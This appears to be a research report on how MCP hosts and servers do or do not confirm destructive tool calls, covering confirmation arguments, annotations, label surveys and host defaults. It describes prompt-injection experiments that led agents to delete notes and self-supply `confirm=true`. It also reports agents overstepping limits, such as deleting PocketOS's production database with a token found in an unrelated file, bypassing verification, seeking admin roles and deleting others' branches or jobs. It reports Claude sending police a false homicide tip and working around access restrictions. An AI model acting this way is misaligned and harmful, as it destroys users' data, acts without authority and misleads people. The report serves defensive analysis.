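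A fail-closed server avoids this by refusing whenever it cannot get an answer. Yao and colleagues connect this with the principle of fail-safe defaults, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. But such a server is unusable on many hosts. Gemini CLI asks the user before the call but does not relay elicitation, so the user can approve a deletion that the server then refuses because it cannot get an answer. VS Code asks before the call and also relays elicitation, so the user may have to answer twice.

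Few servers use elicitation. Yao and colleagues sampled 1,000 repositories of server code, and 36 mentioned it. They read all 36 and found 168 tools, in 19 repositories, that by default ask before a destructive action. If the host cannot relay the question, 38 of these tools refuse to act and 30 go ahead. The other 100 rely instead on an argument that the model can set itself.

### Why `confirm=true` is not a human check

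Many servers build confirmation into the deleting tool by giving it an extra argument, often called `confirm`. The tool does nothing unless this argument is true. If the agent calls `delete_file` without it, the server returns a message that the call needs `confirm=true`. This method requires no form and no host support.

The host passes this message to the model like any other error, and the model outputs the same request with `confirm=true` added. The server then deletes the file without any person having been asked. Some servers use a preview and a token that the agent must send back, or a "dry run" setting that the agent must switch off. These have the same weakness, because the model can supply everything the server requires.

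Such an argument has some value because it makes the model check its action again, which might reveal that it confused two files. But it cannot protect against a model that has confidently misunderstood the task or is following planted instructions.

Yao and colleagues tested this with three versions of a small server they wrote, which kept a list of notes in memory. One version only labelled its delete tool as destructive, one asked the user through elicitation and refused to delete without approval, and one required a confirmation argument. They told the agents to delete a particular note, left the approval settings at their defaults and read the outcome from the server's log.

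In the label-only version, the terminal agent opencode and four SDKs deleted the note without asking the user. In the version with the argument, the model set the argument and the deletion went through. In the elicitation version, four of these five hosts had not declared support for elicitation, so the server refused the deletion. The fifth, an SDK called fast-agent, displayed the form, and the note survived. Codex CLI and Crush, run interactively, showed a dialog before any call reached the server, and cancelling the dialog prevented the call.

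The models often set the argument before being told about it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash set `confirm=true` on its first call in 135 of 160 runs without asking the user, so the argument no longer served as a way to get the user's confirmation. No harm followed, because the user had requested that deletion.

Prompt injection made the difference between the versions clearer. The researchers asked the agents to list the notes and delete one, and planted text in the list that called for deleting another. They tested four styles of planted text on five low-cost models and the four SDKs, with 240 runs for each model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never deleted the extra note. The other four models deleted it in 479 of their 960 runs, from 10 of 240 for Gemma 4 to 215 of 240 for GPT-4o-mini.

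| Protection on the deleting tool | Attempts to delete the extra note | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive label only | 180 | 180 |
| Confirmation argument, not mentioned in the planted text | 169 | 127 |
| Confirmation argument, mentioned in the planted text | 175 | 172 |

The label stopped none of the attempts, because none of the four SDKs acts on it by default. The argument stopped a quarter of the attempts when the planted text left it out, and almost none when the text included it. An attacker can find the argument in a public server's code or list of tools, so the last row is more realistic.

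How often a model attempts the deletion depends heavily on the model. The models tested here were cheap, so the rate of 479 in 960 is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. The first row of the table depends much less on the choice of model, because nothing in these setups stops the deletion once a model requests it.

### What happens when servers and hosts meet

To find out how often a destructive call would reach a person, Yao and colleagues measured what servers do by default and combined it with what hosts do. MCP's official registry listed 29,242 GitHub repositories, of which 17,554 were public, active, original projects in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. They took the 200 with the most stars and 800 at random from the rest. A rule-based program found 16,711 tools in these 1,000 repositories and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive, based on signs such as a verb like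 "delete" in the name. They set aside 100 tools used to develop the program, then drew the 366 that the two language models classified, with a third model settling disagreements. Of these, 269 were classified as destructive in the study's wide sense.

Each of the 800 random repositories in this sample represents about 22 in the registry, while each of the top 200 represents only itself. The researchers therefore weighted every tool by the inverse of its chance of selection.

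The flagging program also turned out to miss a lot. In 40 repositories whose tools the models listed in full, there were 319 destructive tools, and the program had flagged 54. Yao and colleagues added the missed ones to their estimate, which gave these shares of all destructive tools by the strongest confirmation in the server:

| Confirmation in the server | Share of destructive tools | Who has the last word if the host doesn't prompt |
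|---|---|---|
| None, and no destructive label | 70% | The model |
| A destructive label only | 20% | The model |
| An argument or token that the model can supply | 8.9% | The model |
| Elicitation, fail-open | 0.2% | A person, if the host relays the question; otherwise the model |
| Elicitation or another human channel, fail-closed | 0.5% | A person |

The "other human channel" might be a web page where the user has to approve the action. The top two rows add up to the headline figure of an estimated 90 per cent of destructive tools with no confirmation of their own (95 per cent confidence interval 82 to 95). Leaving out any one of the 40 fully listed repositories keeps the estimate between 87 and 91 per cent. The split between the two rows is much less certain, and the share with neither confirmation nor a label could be anywhere from 43 to 88 per cent.

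The researchers paired each of the 269 tools with each host and worked out from the code what would happen to a call. For the 25 applications, 60.7 per cent of pairs had no enforced human approval. The host prompted a person in 31.9 per cent. The server reached a person in only 2.9 per cent, through elicitation or its own channel, and refused the call in 0.4 per cent. Qwen Code's classifier accounted for the remaining 3.9 per cent. Across all 41 hosts, including SDKs, 74.9 per cent of pairs had no enforced human approval.

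The ungated share depends almost entirely on the hosts' defaults. Sixteen of the 25 applications (64 per cent) have no approval step, and the ungated share is only slightly lower because servers so rarely add one. The result therefore depends on which applications are included. When the researchers added seven closed-source ones, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor, the ungated share fell from 60.7 to 47.5 per cent, almost exactly the drop one would expect if those seven left no pair ungated. The researchers relied on documentation for these seven because they could not read the code.

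The 60.7 per cent figure also counts pairs of applications and destructive tools, rather than users or tool calls. Many of these pairs may not be on anyone's computer, and a handful of hosts probably account for most use. If those hosts ask, people see prompts far more often than the figure suggests, but if their users have clicked "always allow", they see them less often. The figure describes what would happen if a person picked an application and a destructive tool from these lists and changed no settings, and it can't be converted into a rate of accidents.

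### What would close the gap, and what it would cost

Yao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if one side changed its behaviour. For the 25 applications, the percentages are:

| Change | Destructive pairs that run without approval | Destructive pairs in which the server refuses | Non-destructive pairs in which the user has to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 0.7 | 32.5 |
| Every host relays elicitation | 56.7 | 0.0 | 35.2 |
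| Every host prompts unless a label marks the tool as safe | 5.4 | 0.7 | 82.6 |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless a person has answered the server | 0.0 | 71.0 | 32.5 |

The refusals in this table include calls that the user had already approved in the host's own prompt, so the starting figure is a little higher than the 0.4 per cent above.

Universal support for elicitation would change little, because few servers send questions for a host to relay. It would still help the users of those servers and end the refusals caused by missing support.

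Making every destructive tool fail closed would eliminate unapproved calls, but it would also make most of the tools unusable. Across all 41 hosts, 79.4 per cent of pairs would end in a refusal. In 14.4 per cent of all pairs, the user would have approved the call in the host's prompt before the server refused it. To avoid this, Yao and colleagues suggest that hosts could declare to servers that they obtain human approval, so that a server would need to refuse only where nobody had asked the user. A host could make this declaration falsely, but the study assumes that hosts are honest, and a dishonest host could just as easily fake the user's answer to an elicitation.

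The most effective change is for hosts to apply MCP's defaults. A host then treats a tool as safe only if the server has labelled it read-only or non-destructive, and prompts the person if the tool is unlabelled. The ungated share falls to 5.4 per cent, and is the same for applications and SDKs because the hosts' own defaults no longer matter. Servers wouldn't have to change their code.

The remaining 5.4 per cent are tools that the study counts as destructive and whose servers label them otherwise. Some of these labels must be wrong, but others may be correct under MCP's narrower definition. A host could catch both kinds by asking a person before running any tool not labelled read-only, as VS Code and Codex's `writes` mode do, although a tool that deletes things but is labelled read-only would still get through. The 5.4 per cent is too low for destructive tools as a whole, because the flagging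 program missed some. Counting those, the share across all 41 hosts is at least 10.6 per cent.

The drawback, shown in the last column, is that the share of non-destructive pairs in which the user has to answer a question rises from 32.5 to 82.6 per cent. The rule is bad at separating dangerous tools from those that merely look dangerous, mostly because so few of the latter have a label that exempts them from the question. The figure does not mean that four in five harmless calls would cause an interruption, because these pairs come only from the 97 tools that the program flagged as potentially destructive and that turned out not to be. The program did not flag most tools with names like `get_invoice` or `list_files`.

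The number of questions in a session depends on how many calls the agent makes rather than how many tools it has. Suppose an agent makes fifty calls to list files in folders and then one call to delete a file. Under Codex CLI's rule, the user is asked once if the tools are labelled accurately. If the server has no labels, the user is asked 51 times, unless they tell the host to stop asking. An application that never asks will delete the file without a question, with or without labels.

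Better labels would remove most of those 51 questions, but prompts can also increase for other reasons. An analysis by M. Stein of 177,436 public MCP tools, cited by Majeed and colleagues, found that tools that directly change outside systems rose from 27 to 65 per cent of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026. As this share rises, a host that exempts only read-only tools would have to ask more often, even if every server labelled its tools correctly.

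## Whether the labels are present and true

The argument for asking first assumes that tools carry true labels. When Basil Hosmer of Anthropic proposed adding tool annotations to MCP, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, replied that the information would be very useful if a host could trust it, but wondered how a host could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". The server's developer writes the label, and a malicious developer can put `readOnlyHint: true` on a tool that deletes files.

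Hosmer did not dispute this. Hosmer argued that hosts should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display name, but "especially the ones that describe operational properties". According to the Model Context Protocol blog, the compromise was to call all the annotations hints and have hosts treat them as untrusted by default. It also let each host decide how far to rely on them, depending on how familiar the server is. This leaves Spahr-Summers's question to the hosts, most of which treat any installed server as trusted.

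Even good reasons to trust a server only rule out deliberately false labels. A company can be sure that its own developers are honest and still run a server whose labels are wrong because nobody updated them when the code changed.

### What a false label costs

A false label can make a host too careful or not careful enough, and the costs are very different:

| Field | If the host believes a false "safe" value | If the host believes a false "risky" value |
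|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | A change goes through without a prompt | The user answers an unnecessary prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | A deletion goes through without a prompt | The user answers an unnecessary prompt |
| `idempotentHint` | The host retries a call and, for example, pays an invoice twice | The host gives up on a call that it could safely have repeated |
| `openWorldHint` | Text from outside reaches the model without extra scrutiny | The host scrutinises harmless text |

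A host can accept a warning label from any server. Someone who writes a malicious server gains little by admitting that a tool deletes files, and a false warning delays the user by only a few seconds. The host needs to trust the server only when a label marks a tool as safe. The Model Context Protocol blog says that a host can't act on `readOnlyHint` from an untrusted server, because skipping a prompt makes sense only if the label is true.

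A destructive label adds no information for a host that follows MCP's cautious defaults, because the host already assumes that an unlabelled tool is destructive. Only reassuring labels add information for such a host, so Spahr-Summers's objection applies to everything the labels could do for it. Warnings from untrusted servers would mainly help hosts that run unlabelled tools without asking, and almost none of those hosts read the labels.

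The blog also gives a test for new annotations. If an annotation's usefulness depends on its being true, it is a contract and belongs in the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime. By this test, `readOnlyHint` is a poor fit for a hint whenever a host uses it to skip a confirmation prompt.

### How many tools have labels

Three surveys from 2026 counted labels and got very different results. In the largest, *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) sent a `tools/list` request to all 9,234 servers in MCP's official registry that offered a remote address on 27 July 2026. A little over half replied with at least one tool, giving 98,291 tools. Of these, 74.0 per cent set at least one of the four fields.

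One publisher, Pipeworx, accounts for 45 per cent of those tools and sets all four fields on every one. Without Pipeworx, the share of tools with at least one field set falls to 52.8 per cent.

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from the 7,258 active ones that users install on their own machines through npm, the main JavaScript package library. Afsar tried to start each server once, without credentials or repairs, and 195 started. These offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8 per cent had no annotations. The share was 41.5 per cent in an earlier set of well-known servers that Afsar had picked by hand.

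*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest count, with annotations on 325 of 1,856 tools. The tools came from 100 projects on GitHub. To choose them, the researchers ranked projects by stars and kept only actual MCP servers.

| Survey | Servers | Tools | Share with at least one label |
|---|---|---|---|
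| Trofimov and Novikov, remote servers | 4,838 | 98,291 | 74.0% |
| The same without Pipeworx | 3,564 | 54,064 | 52.8% |
| Afsar, random local servers | 195 | 2,766 | 41.2% |
| Shi, Fu and colleagues, popular GitHub projects | 100 | 1,856 | 17.5% |

Some of the spread comes from the choice of servers. Popularity alone probably doesn't explain the low figure in the last row, since Afsar's well-known servers had more labels than the random ones. Older data may be part of the reason. Shi, Fu and colleagues don't date their tool lists, but they searched for vulnerabilities in February 2026, months before the other two surveys, so their lists may be older too.

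Counting tools instead of servers also makes the figures unstable. In Afsar's sample, 72 servers labelled all their tools, 122 labelled none, and no server labelled only some. One server had 300 tools, more than a tenth of the total, so its developer's decision alone could move the result by about eleven percentage points. The share of servers that label their tools, 37 per cent in that sample, is more informative for a user who connects one server.

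A label's presence is also weak evidence that someone thought about the tool. In Trofimov and Novikov's census, 39.9 per cent of all tools were labelled read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world. This combination is Pipeworx's template, and the share drops to 7.3 per cent when its tools are excluded. Other publishers do distinguish between their tools, though coarsely. About three quarters of the servers that had several tools and set any field used more than one combination of values.

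Most of the labels mark a tool as read-only or non-destructive. Leaving out Pipeworx, at least 26.0 per cent of tools are labelled read-only, and another 8.5 per cent are labelled as making changes but not destructive ones. Only 3.2 per cent have a destructive label that applies (3.1 per cent with Pipeworx included), so for every destructive label there are about eleven that could remove a prompt.

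That ratio is a problem because more than 3.1 per cent of tools can do damage. In the 40 code repositories whose tools Yao and colleagues listed in full, 21 per cent of the 1,519 tools were destructive in the study's wider sense. Those tools came from different servers, but missing labels probably explain much of the gap, since Yao and colleagues estimate that most destructive tools have no destructive label.

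### What tools declare and what their code does

None of the three surveys checked whether the labels were true. Trofimov and Novikov never called a tool, and Afsar called none that could change anything. No published study appears to have measured how often tools labelled read-only make changes, although this is the error that matters most. The nearest figure comes from Yao and colleagues, who found that 5.4 per cent of pairs would still run without approval because of a label marking them as safe. That figure does not separate read-only labels from `destructiveHint: false`.

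The evidence about tools' free-text descriptions is better. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared descriptions with code for 2,214 Python servers. For each tool, their program collected the function that runs when an agent calls the tool, its helper functions, and any sensitive operations such as network requests. The program then gave the description and code to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asked in separate prompts whether they were consistent and whether they were inconsistent. If the answers conflicted, it used a third prompt to have the model weigh the two explanations and decide.

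The researchers used two opposite questions because the model's answer depended on the wording. On a hand-checked sample, the first question alone found only 47 per cent of the real mismatches. The second found all of them, but a fifth of the mismatches it flagged were not real. With arbitration, 96 per cent of the flagged mismatches were real, and the method found 97 per cent of the real mismatches in the sample.

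The program flagged 1,907 of the 17,030 tools that had a description, or 11.2 per cent. The paper's headline figure of 9.93 per cent is lower because its total includes tools without a description. The true share is probably somewhat higher than 11.2 per cent. Flagged tools made up half of the hand-checked sample, so the sample makes misses look rarer than they are. The reviewers found five mismatches among the sample's 200 unflagged tools. At that rate, the program missed about 380 tools in the full set, and about 13 per cent of the described tools are inconsistent.

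Most of the mismatches have little to do with safety. The commonest kind, 35 per cent of the total, is a description that promises more than the code does. Undeclared side effects make up about a quarter, which is roughly 2.8 per cent of the described tools. The researchers use the term for hidden changes to stored data or settings, heavy use of computing resources, and data sent elsewhere without notice. Their cases include:

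- a tool described as saving code to a file, which also changes the file's permissions
- a "local" PDF converter that uploads the document to an outside service
- a trading tool whose description promises that the user must approve each order, while the code submits the order directly

If the PDF converter's author had labelled it from its description, they would have wrongly set `openWorldHint` to false. The third case is worse because a host's developer who believed the description might leave out a prompt, assuming the server already had one.

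These findings don't give an error rate for labels, because the study did not look at annotations. If a tool's description leaves out a side effect, the description is incomplete, but a read-only label on that tool would be false because the tool does make changes. A tool author who forgot the side effect when writing the description could easily forget it again when setting the label, but may also have left the label off or set it correctly.

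The rate also depends on the checker. Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested their program against MCPDiff, an earlier program that they rebuilt from its published method, on 280 tools for which they had created mismatches. Their program caught 263 and MCPDiff caught 112. The test favours their program, since they designed the mismatches around their own categories. On hidden changes to stored data or settings, the category closest to a false read-only label, their program caught 39 of 40 and MCPDiff caught 26.

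Deliberately false labels may be much rarer than mistaken ones. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) reports a search of the code of 14,353 servers for tool descriptions with hidden instructions to the model, a well-known attack, and the search found none. It used fixed text patterns, so it would have missed a disguised attack, and a server's author can lie in a label without hiding instructions. But if most false labels are mistakes, checking labels is worthwhile even for servers whose authors the user trusts.

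### Review before publication

A registry could check labels before it lists a server. Shi, Zhang and colleagues recommend that registries ask for evidence that descriptions match the code and reject clear mismatches. MCP's official registry cannot check a label, or show later that someone changed it, because its format has no place for tool definitions. Kraishan downloaded all 72,606 of the registry's version records in August 2026, and none contained a tool definition.

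App stores can also ask developers to justify the value of each label, as OpenAI's reviewers do. Writing a justification makes the developer think about the label and gives the reviewer something to question, but it proves little about the code unless the reviewer also reads or runs that code.

A review of a server also goes out of date quickly. Of the 8,900 servers in the registry with more than one version, 51 per cent changed their description, packages or remote address between versions. At least half of those made their first change within a day of publication. Most of the changes were probably routine. However, 370 servers kept their name but moved their remote address to a different host, and neither the registry nor a user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

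Users who vet projects themselves often rely on GitHub stars. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a project's stars and the number of security problems the scanner reported.

### Reading the code

Static analysis examines a program without running it. It can find a write operation in code that the tool rarely uses, which a few trial runs would probably miss. The simplest scanners search for text such as a command that opens a file for writing, and cannot determine whether the tool ever runs that command.

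Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand and found that 56 per cent were real. The figure was 93 per cent for dependencies without a fixed version, which are visible in a single line of text, but 17 per cent for command injection, where the scanner would have to determine whether outside text reaches a command. Detecting whether a tool changes its environment is usually hard in the same way, because the write may be several functions away from the tool's entry point. The method that Shi, Zhang and colleagues used for descriptions follows calls between functions, and researchers could adapt it to compare code with `readOnlyHint`.

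Static analysis needs the code, which suppliers of remote servers often keep private. By Afsar's figures, the share of registry entries offering only a remote server rose from 42.6 to 49.7 per cent between 14 July and 22 August 2026.

### Running the tool in a test environment

A tester can also run the tool in an isolated environment and record what it does. If a tool labelled read-only deletes a file there, the label is false. If nothing changes, the label could still be false, because the tool may write only when it gets other arguments or finds other data.

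*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes a program that searches a server's code for risky operations, then runs the server in a container and records file access, network connections and commands at the operating-system level. In a trial on nine deliberately vulnerable servers, the code search flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript ones, because it could not analyse JavaScript. The container runs flagged all nine.

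The test included no harmless servers, so the perfect score does not show how often the program raises false alarms. Five of the seven JavaScript servers received the same risk score, 60.7, although their flaws ranged from planted instructions to outdated packages. The monitor may have been reacting to something that all JavaScript servers do when they start.

Getting arbitrary servers to run is a practical obstacle to testing. Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-SandboxScan*, completed basic test runs for 35 of 100 repositories. Their follow-up tests generated arguments from each tool's schema but skipped any tool whose name or description suggested deleting, writing or running something. Skipping these tools is sensible when the tester has no safe copy of the data, but it means a `delete_user` tool falsely labelled read-only would never be run. Comparing the tool's name with its label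 would catch that case with much less work.

A test environment on the user's side is not enough to check the labels on a remote server's tools. Any change a tool makes happens on the supplier's machines, where the tester cannot see it, and a trial call acts on real data unless the supplier provides a test account.

### Signatures, pins and alerts

A digital signature on a tool's definition shows who published it and that nobody has altered it since. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes an extension to MCP that would have servers prove their identity this way before a host admits them. This would stop someone from passing off their server as someone else's, but a publisher could still sign a false label.

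Pinning means the host stores a fingerprint of the definition a user approved, and refuses or asks again if it changes. This stops an author from quietly relabelling `delete_file` as read-only after installation. Pinning the definition does nothing if the code changes and the label stays the same. Pinning the version of the server's package covers more, though not everything. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the responses of 59 tools, fixed the version of each server, and repeated the same calls over eleven weeks. Seven tools still changed their responses, though none of the changes looked malicious. Three of them provided weather information, and their content had been due for an update. Another three changed after a reinstallation, because the pinned server allowed a range of versions for one of the libraries it used.

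Chen and colleagues propose repeating such calls as a check. The host records trusted responses to a set of requests, later resends a secret selection of those requests, and refuses the tool if the answers differ too much. In a test with an agent, they replaced tools with lookalikes that returned altered values. Wrong values reached the agent in 15 of 16 tasks without the check and in 9 with it. The wrong values that got past the check all came from two tools, and none of the recorded requests could reveal that those tools had changed.

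A more basic weakness of this method for checking read-only labels is that it compares responses, and a tool can return the right answer while also changing or copying something. Sending the requests also runs the tool, so Chen and colleagues limit them to read-only tools or isolated copies. On a live service, a tester would therefore have to trust the read-only label before testing it.

Alerts about changed tools are the least demanding remedy. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) describes an inventory of a server's tools that a developer can compare across updates to spot changed descriptions or argument schemas. Kraishan suggests that the registry publish such comparisons in a form that hosts can read. A host could also make the comparison itself by saving each `tools/list` reply and checking the next one against it.

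An alert shows that the text has changed, but not whether the old or the new version is true. Alerts about every edit would also be frequent, since 36 per cent of the servers with several versions had rewritten their description in the registry at least once. A host could limit the interruptions by accepting any change that makes a label more cautious and asking the user only when a label becomes more reassuring. Nobody knows how often the user would then be asked, because the official registry keeps no history of labels.

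## Why one tool can be harmless in one call and ruinous in the next

Even if every server labelled its tools correctly, the host would still receive the labels in the reply to `tools/list`, before the agent has chosen a file, a query or a recipient. A label set that early has to cover everything the tool might later do. A routine call can become damaging because of its arguments, the state of the system it acts on, the destination of any data, or what the user has authorised, and the label can't reflect any of these.

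### Arguments

One of the example tools in Model Context Protocol's current specification is `execute_sql`, which runs any query the agent writes on a cloud database. The query `SELECT name FROM customers` lists the customers' names, while `DROP TABLE customers` deletes the table. The tool's author has to choose one set of labels to cover both queries, and the only safe choice is to label the tool destructive. A host that follows the label then asks a person before every `SELECT`, even if an agent looking for a bug runs thirty of them before it changes anything.

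A shell tool is broader still because it can run any command on the user's machine, and a small change to a command can greatly change its effect. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a command to deploy software failed a preliminary check, and the agent retried it with a flag that skips verification.

Arguments can also make an additive call dangerous. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Assigning a role only adds permissions, so the author of an `assign_role` tool could correctly label it non-destructive, whichever role the agent picks.

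### State

Two calls can have identical arguments and very different results. `DELETE FROM orders` deletes every row in the orders table. On a test copy this does no lasting harm, because the developer can reload the data, but on the production database it deletes a business's real orders. The query often doesn't show which database it will reach, because the address is in the connection settings.

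In the version-control program Git, the command `git reset --hard` returns a project's files to the last saved version. It discards nothing if the developer has just saved a version, but if they have worked all afternoon without saving one, it discards that work. Claude Code's classifier therefore receives the project's current Git status before it classifies such a command.

Overwriting a scratch file and deleting rows from a production database are both destructive in MCP's sense. But when Anthropic graded the harm in flagged Claude Code sessions from 0 to 10, it used the first as its example of a 0 and the second as its example of a 7.

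### Destination

`git push` uploads saved work to a repository, usually on another company's servers. Pushing code to a team's private repository is routine, but pushing it to a public one publishes it. The same command, `git push origin main`, can do either, because `origin` is only a nickname for an address in the project's settings. Even the full address may not show whether a push will publish the code, because the owner can make a private repository public without changing its address.

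`openWorldHint` comes closest to distinguishing a push to a public repository from a push to a private one, but it is true for both, since a private repository on GitHub is also an outside system. Claude Code now checks whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted before the command runs.

Agents also change destinations without being asked. In another case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The user had wanted to share the report, but not publicly.

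### Authority

A Git branch is a separate line of work within a project, and it can exist on a developer's machine (local), on a shared server (remote), or both. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local ones. If the user had asked it to delete the remote branches, the same command would have been correct.

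Another user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared cluster of computers. The agent looked up the running jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That job could have belonged to a colleague. If the user had given the job's number, an identical call would have been authorised, so the two cases differ only in the conversation, not in the tool, the arguments or the cluster.

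Even with the conversation available, it is hard to tell whether the user has consented to an action. Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat whatever the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user approves it, and to treat "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an instruction. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that the classifier had let through, and in most of them it had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change) has not agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite shared history.

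A permission prompt can work better here than a label because the user knows what they meant. But the prompt has to include the details the user needs to decide. "Delete job 4127?", for example, doesn't show whose job it is.

### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental companies, use to manage reservations and customer records. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted its production database with one request, which took nine seconds. The agent was running in Cursor, an AI code editor, on the model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the hosting company Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on the command and on where the agent got its access.

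The agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it ran into mismatched credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for an API token, which works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also let its holder delete storage volumes. The agent then used `curl`, a program for sending web requests, to call Railway's `volumeDelete` operation.

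Cursor's terminal is built into the host and needs no MCP labels. If its tools had carried accurate ones, the steps would have looked like this:

| Step | Accurate label | Would a person have been asked? | What a prompt would have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the files for a token | Read-only, closed-world | Only if Cursor was set to ask every time | A search command or a file name, but not what the token allowed |
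| Send the deletion request with `curl` | Destructive, open-world | Depends on Cursor's settings | Railway's address, the token, the word `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID |
| Delete the volume on Railway's side | None: this was an API operation, not an MCP tool | No: the API had no confirmation step | Nothing |

A label would have been most misleading for the search. Reading a file changes nothing, so a host that relies on read-only labels would have let the search run. But the search gave the agent the power to delete the database.

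How Cursor handled the `curl` command depended on its mode. Cursor's *Terminal* describes three. "Ask Every Time" would have shown the command before running it, and "Run Everything" would have run it without asking. The default mode runs commands in a sandbox with restricted network access. Railway's address is not among the sites allowed by default, so the request would have failed, and Cursor would have offered to skip the command, run it without restrictions, or allow it permanently. If the user had put `curl` on the list of allowed commands, it would have run outside the sandbox. Crane does not say which mode PocketOS was using.

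A destructive label on the shell tool would have been accurate but of little help, because it would have applied equally to every harmless command in the session. The text of the command was more useful, because a careful reader could have noticed `volumeDelete` and refused, since the task didn't call for a deletion. But the volume's ID was a string of letters and digits beginning `3d2c42fb`, and nothing in the command showed that it was a production volume. A person who assumed that an agent working in staging was deleting a staging volume might well have approved the command.

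When Crane asked the agent afterwards why it had acted, it gave the same assumption, writing that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what led to the action, but a person with the same information could have made the mistake it describes.

Whether the deletion could be undone also depended on the route used. A volume deleted through Railway's website could be restored for 48 hours, but the API, which the agent used, deleted volumes at once. A Railway employee explained the difference in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's support forum, after another customer lost a volume through the API on 13 April.

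Crane first reported that the latest usable backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from PocketOS's customers, who had no record of the bookings, and Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct reservations from payments, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab, and extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular tasks, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but that the process of creating a token didn't make the choice clear.

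### Harm from an action that only adds

The opposite problem is a correctly reassuring label. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several actions Claude models took on real websites, including submitting a sensitive form.

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test in which it had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the page contained no description.

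The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on to investigators. Anthropic considers all the cases in its report to have had minimal practical impact. But the police did not hear from Anthropic until 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). A more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person in the meantime.

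Submitting a form adds a record and deletes nothing, so `destructiveHint: false` would have been accurate. Anthropic's instructions for the test had a similar weakness, because they prohibited the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

The label `openWorldHint: true` would also have been accurate, and it would have made a host with Codex CLI's default rule stop the call to ask for approval. In an automated test with nobody to answer, the host would have refused the call. The same rule would have blocked a harmless search form if the tool for submitting it had the same labels.

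This tip was harmful because it was false, which no description of the form or the tool could reveal. A real witness could have sent the police the same words, and they might have been valuable. A person supervising the agent would have known that it had seen nobody, and could have recognised the tip as false if the prompt displayed the text.

Some of the other actions in Anthropic's report may have changed nothing, such as when Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Downloading data is read-only in MCP's sense, so a host could rely on an accurate label and skip asking a person, even though the site's owner had not authorised the download.

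### Splitting a broad tool into narrow ones

A server's author can reduce the problem by replacing one broad tool with several narrow ones. For example, the server can offer `read_file`, `list_files` and `delete_file` instead of `manage_files`, so that each tool's label is true of every call. The developer gyorgy recommends this in *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer* because it works with existing hosts and requires only a few more tool definitions. For the agent with thirty `SELECT` queries, a separate `read_query` tool would remove the thirty prompts for those queries and keep the prompt before the change.

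The server then has to enforce the narrow tool's limits. Running the query through a database account without write permission is much safer than checking only that the query begins with `SELECT`, because in some databases a `SELECT` can call a stored function that deletes rows.

An author can separate tools by state or destination in the same way. `reset_test_database` is safe for production if its server has credentials only for the test system, and `push_to_team_repository` can refuse every other address. The server's restrictions provide the protection, and the label only describes it. Splitting tools doesn't help with authority, because the agent can still choose the wrong job even with a tool as narrow as `cancel_job`.

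A shell also can't usefully be split into a few tools, because it is useful for running commands that nobody listed in advance. Narrow tools provide little protection while the agent also has a broad one. Abdelwahab presents Railway's MCP server, which has a fixed set of tools, as a safer route for agents. Accurate labels on those tools would not have helped PocketOS, because the agent had a shell and a token and could call the API directly.

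### Rules that look at the arguments

A host can keep the broad tool and apply rules to what the agent passes to it. *Command approval* describes such rules for the AI assistant made by Seqera, a scientific workflow software company. In the assistant's strictest mode, `echo "hello"` runs automatically because it only prints a word, but `echo "hello" > file.txt` needs approval because the `>` writes the word to a file, replacing whatever was there.

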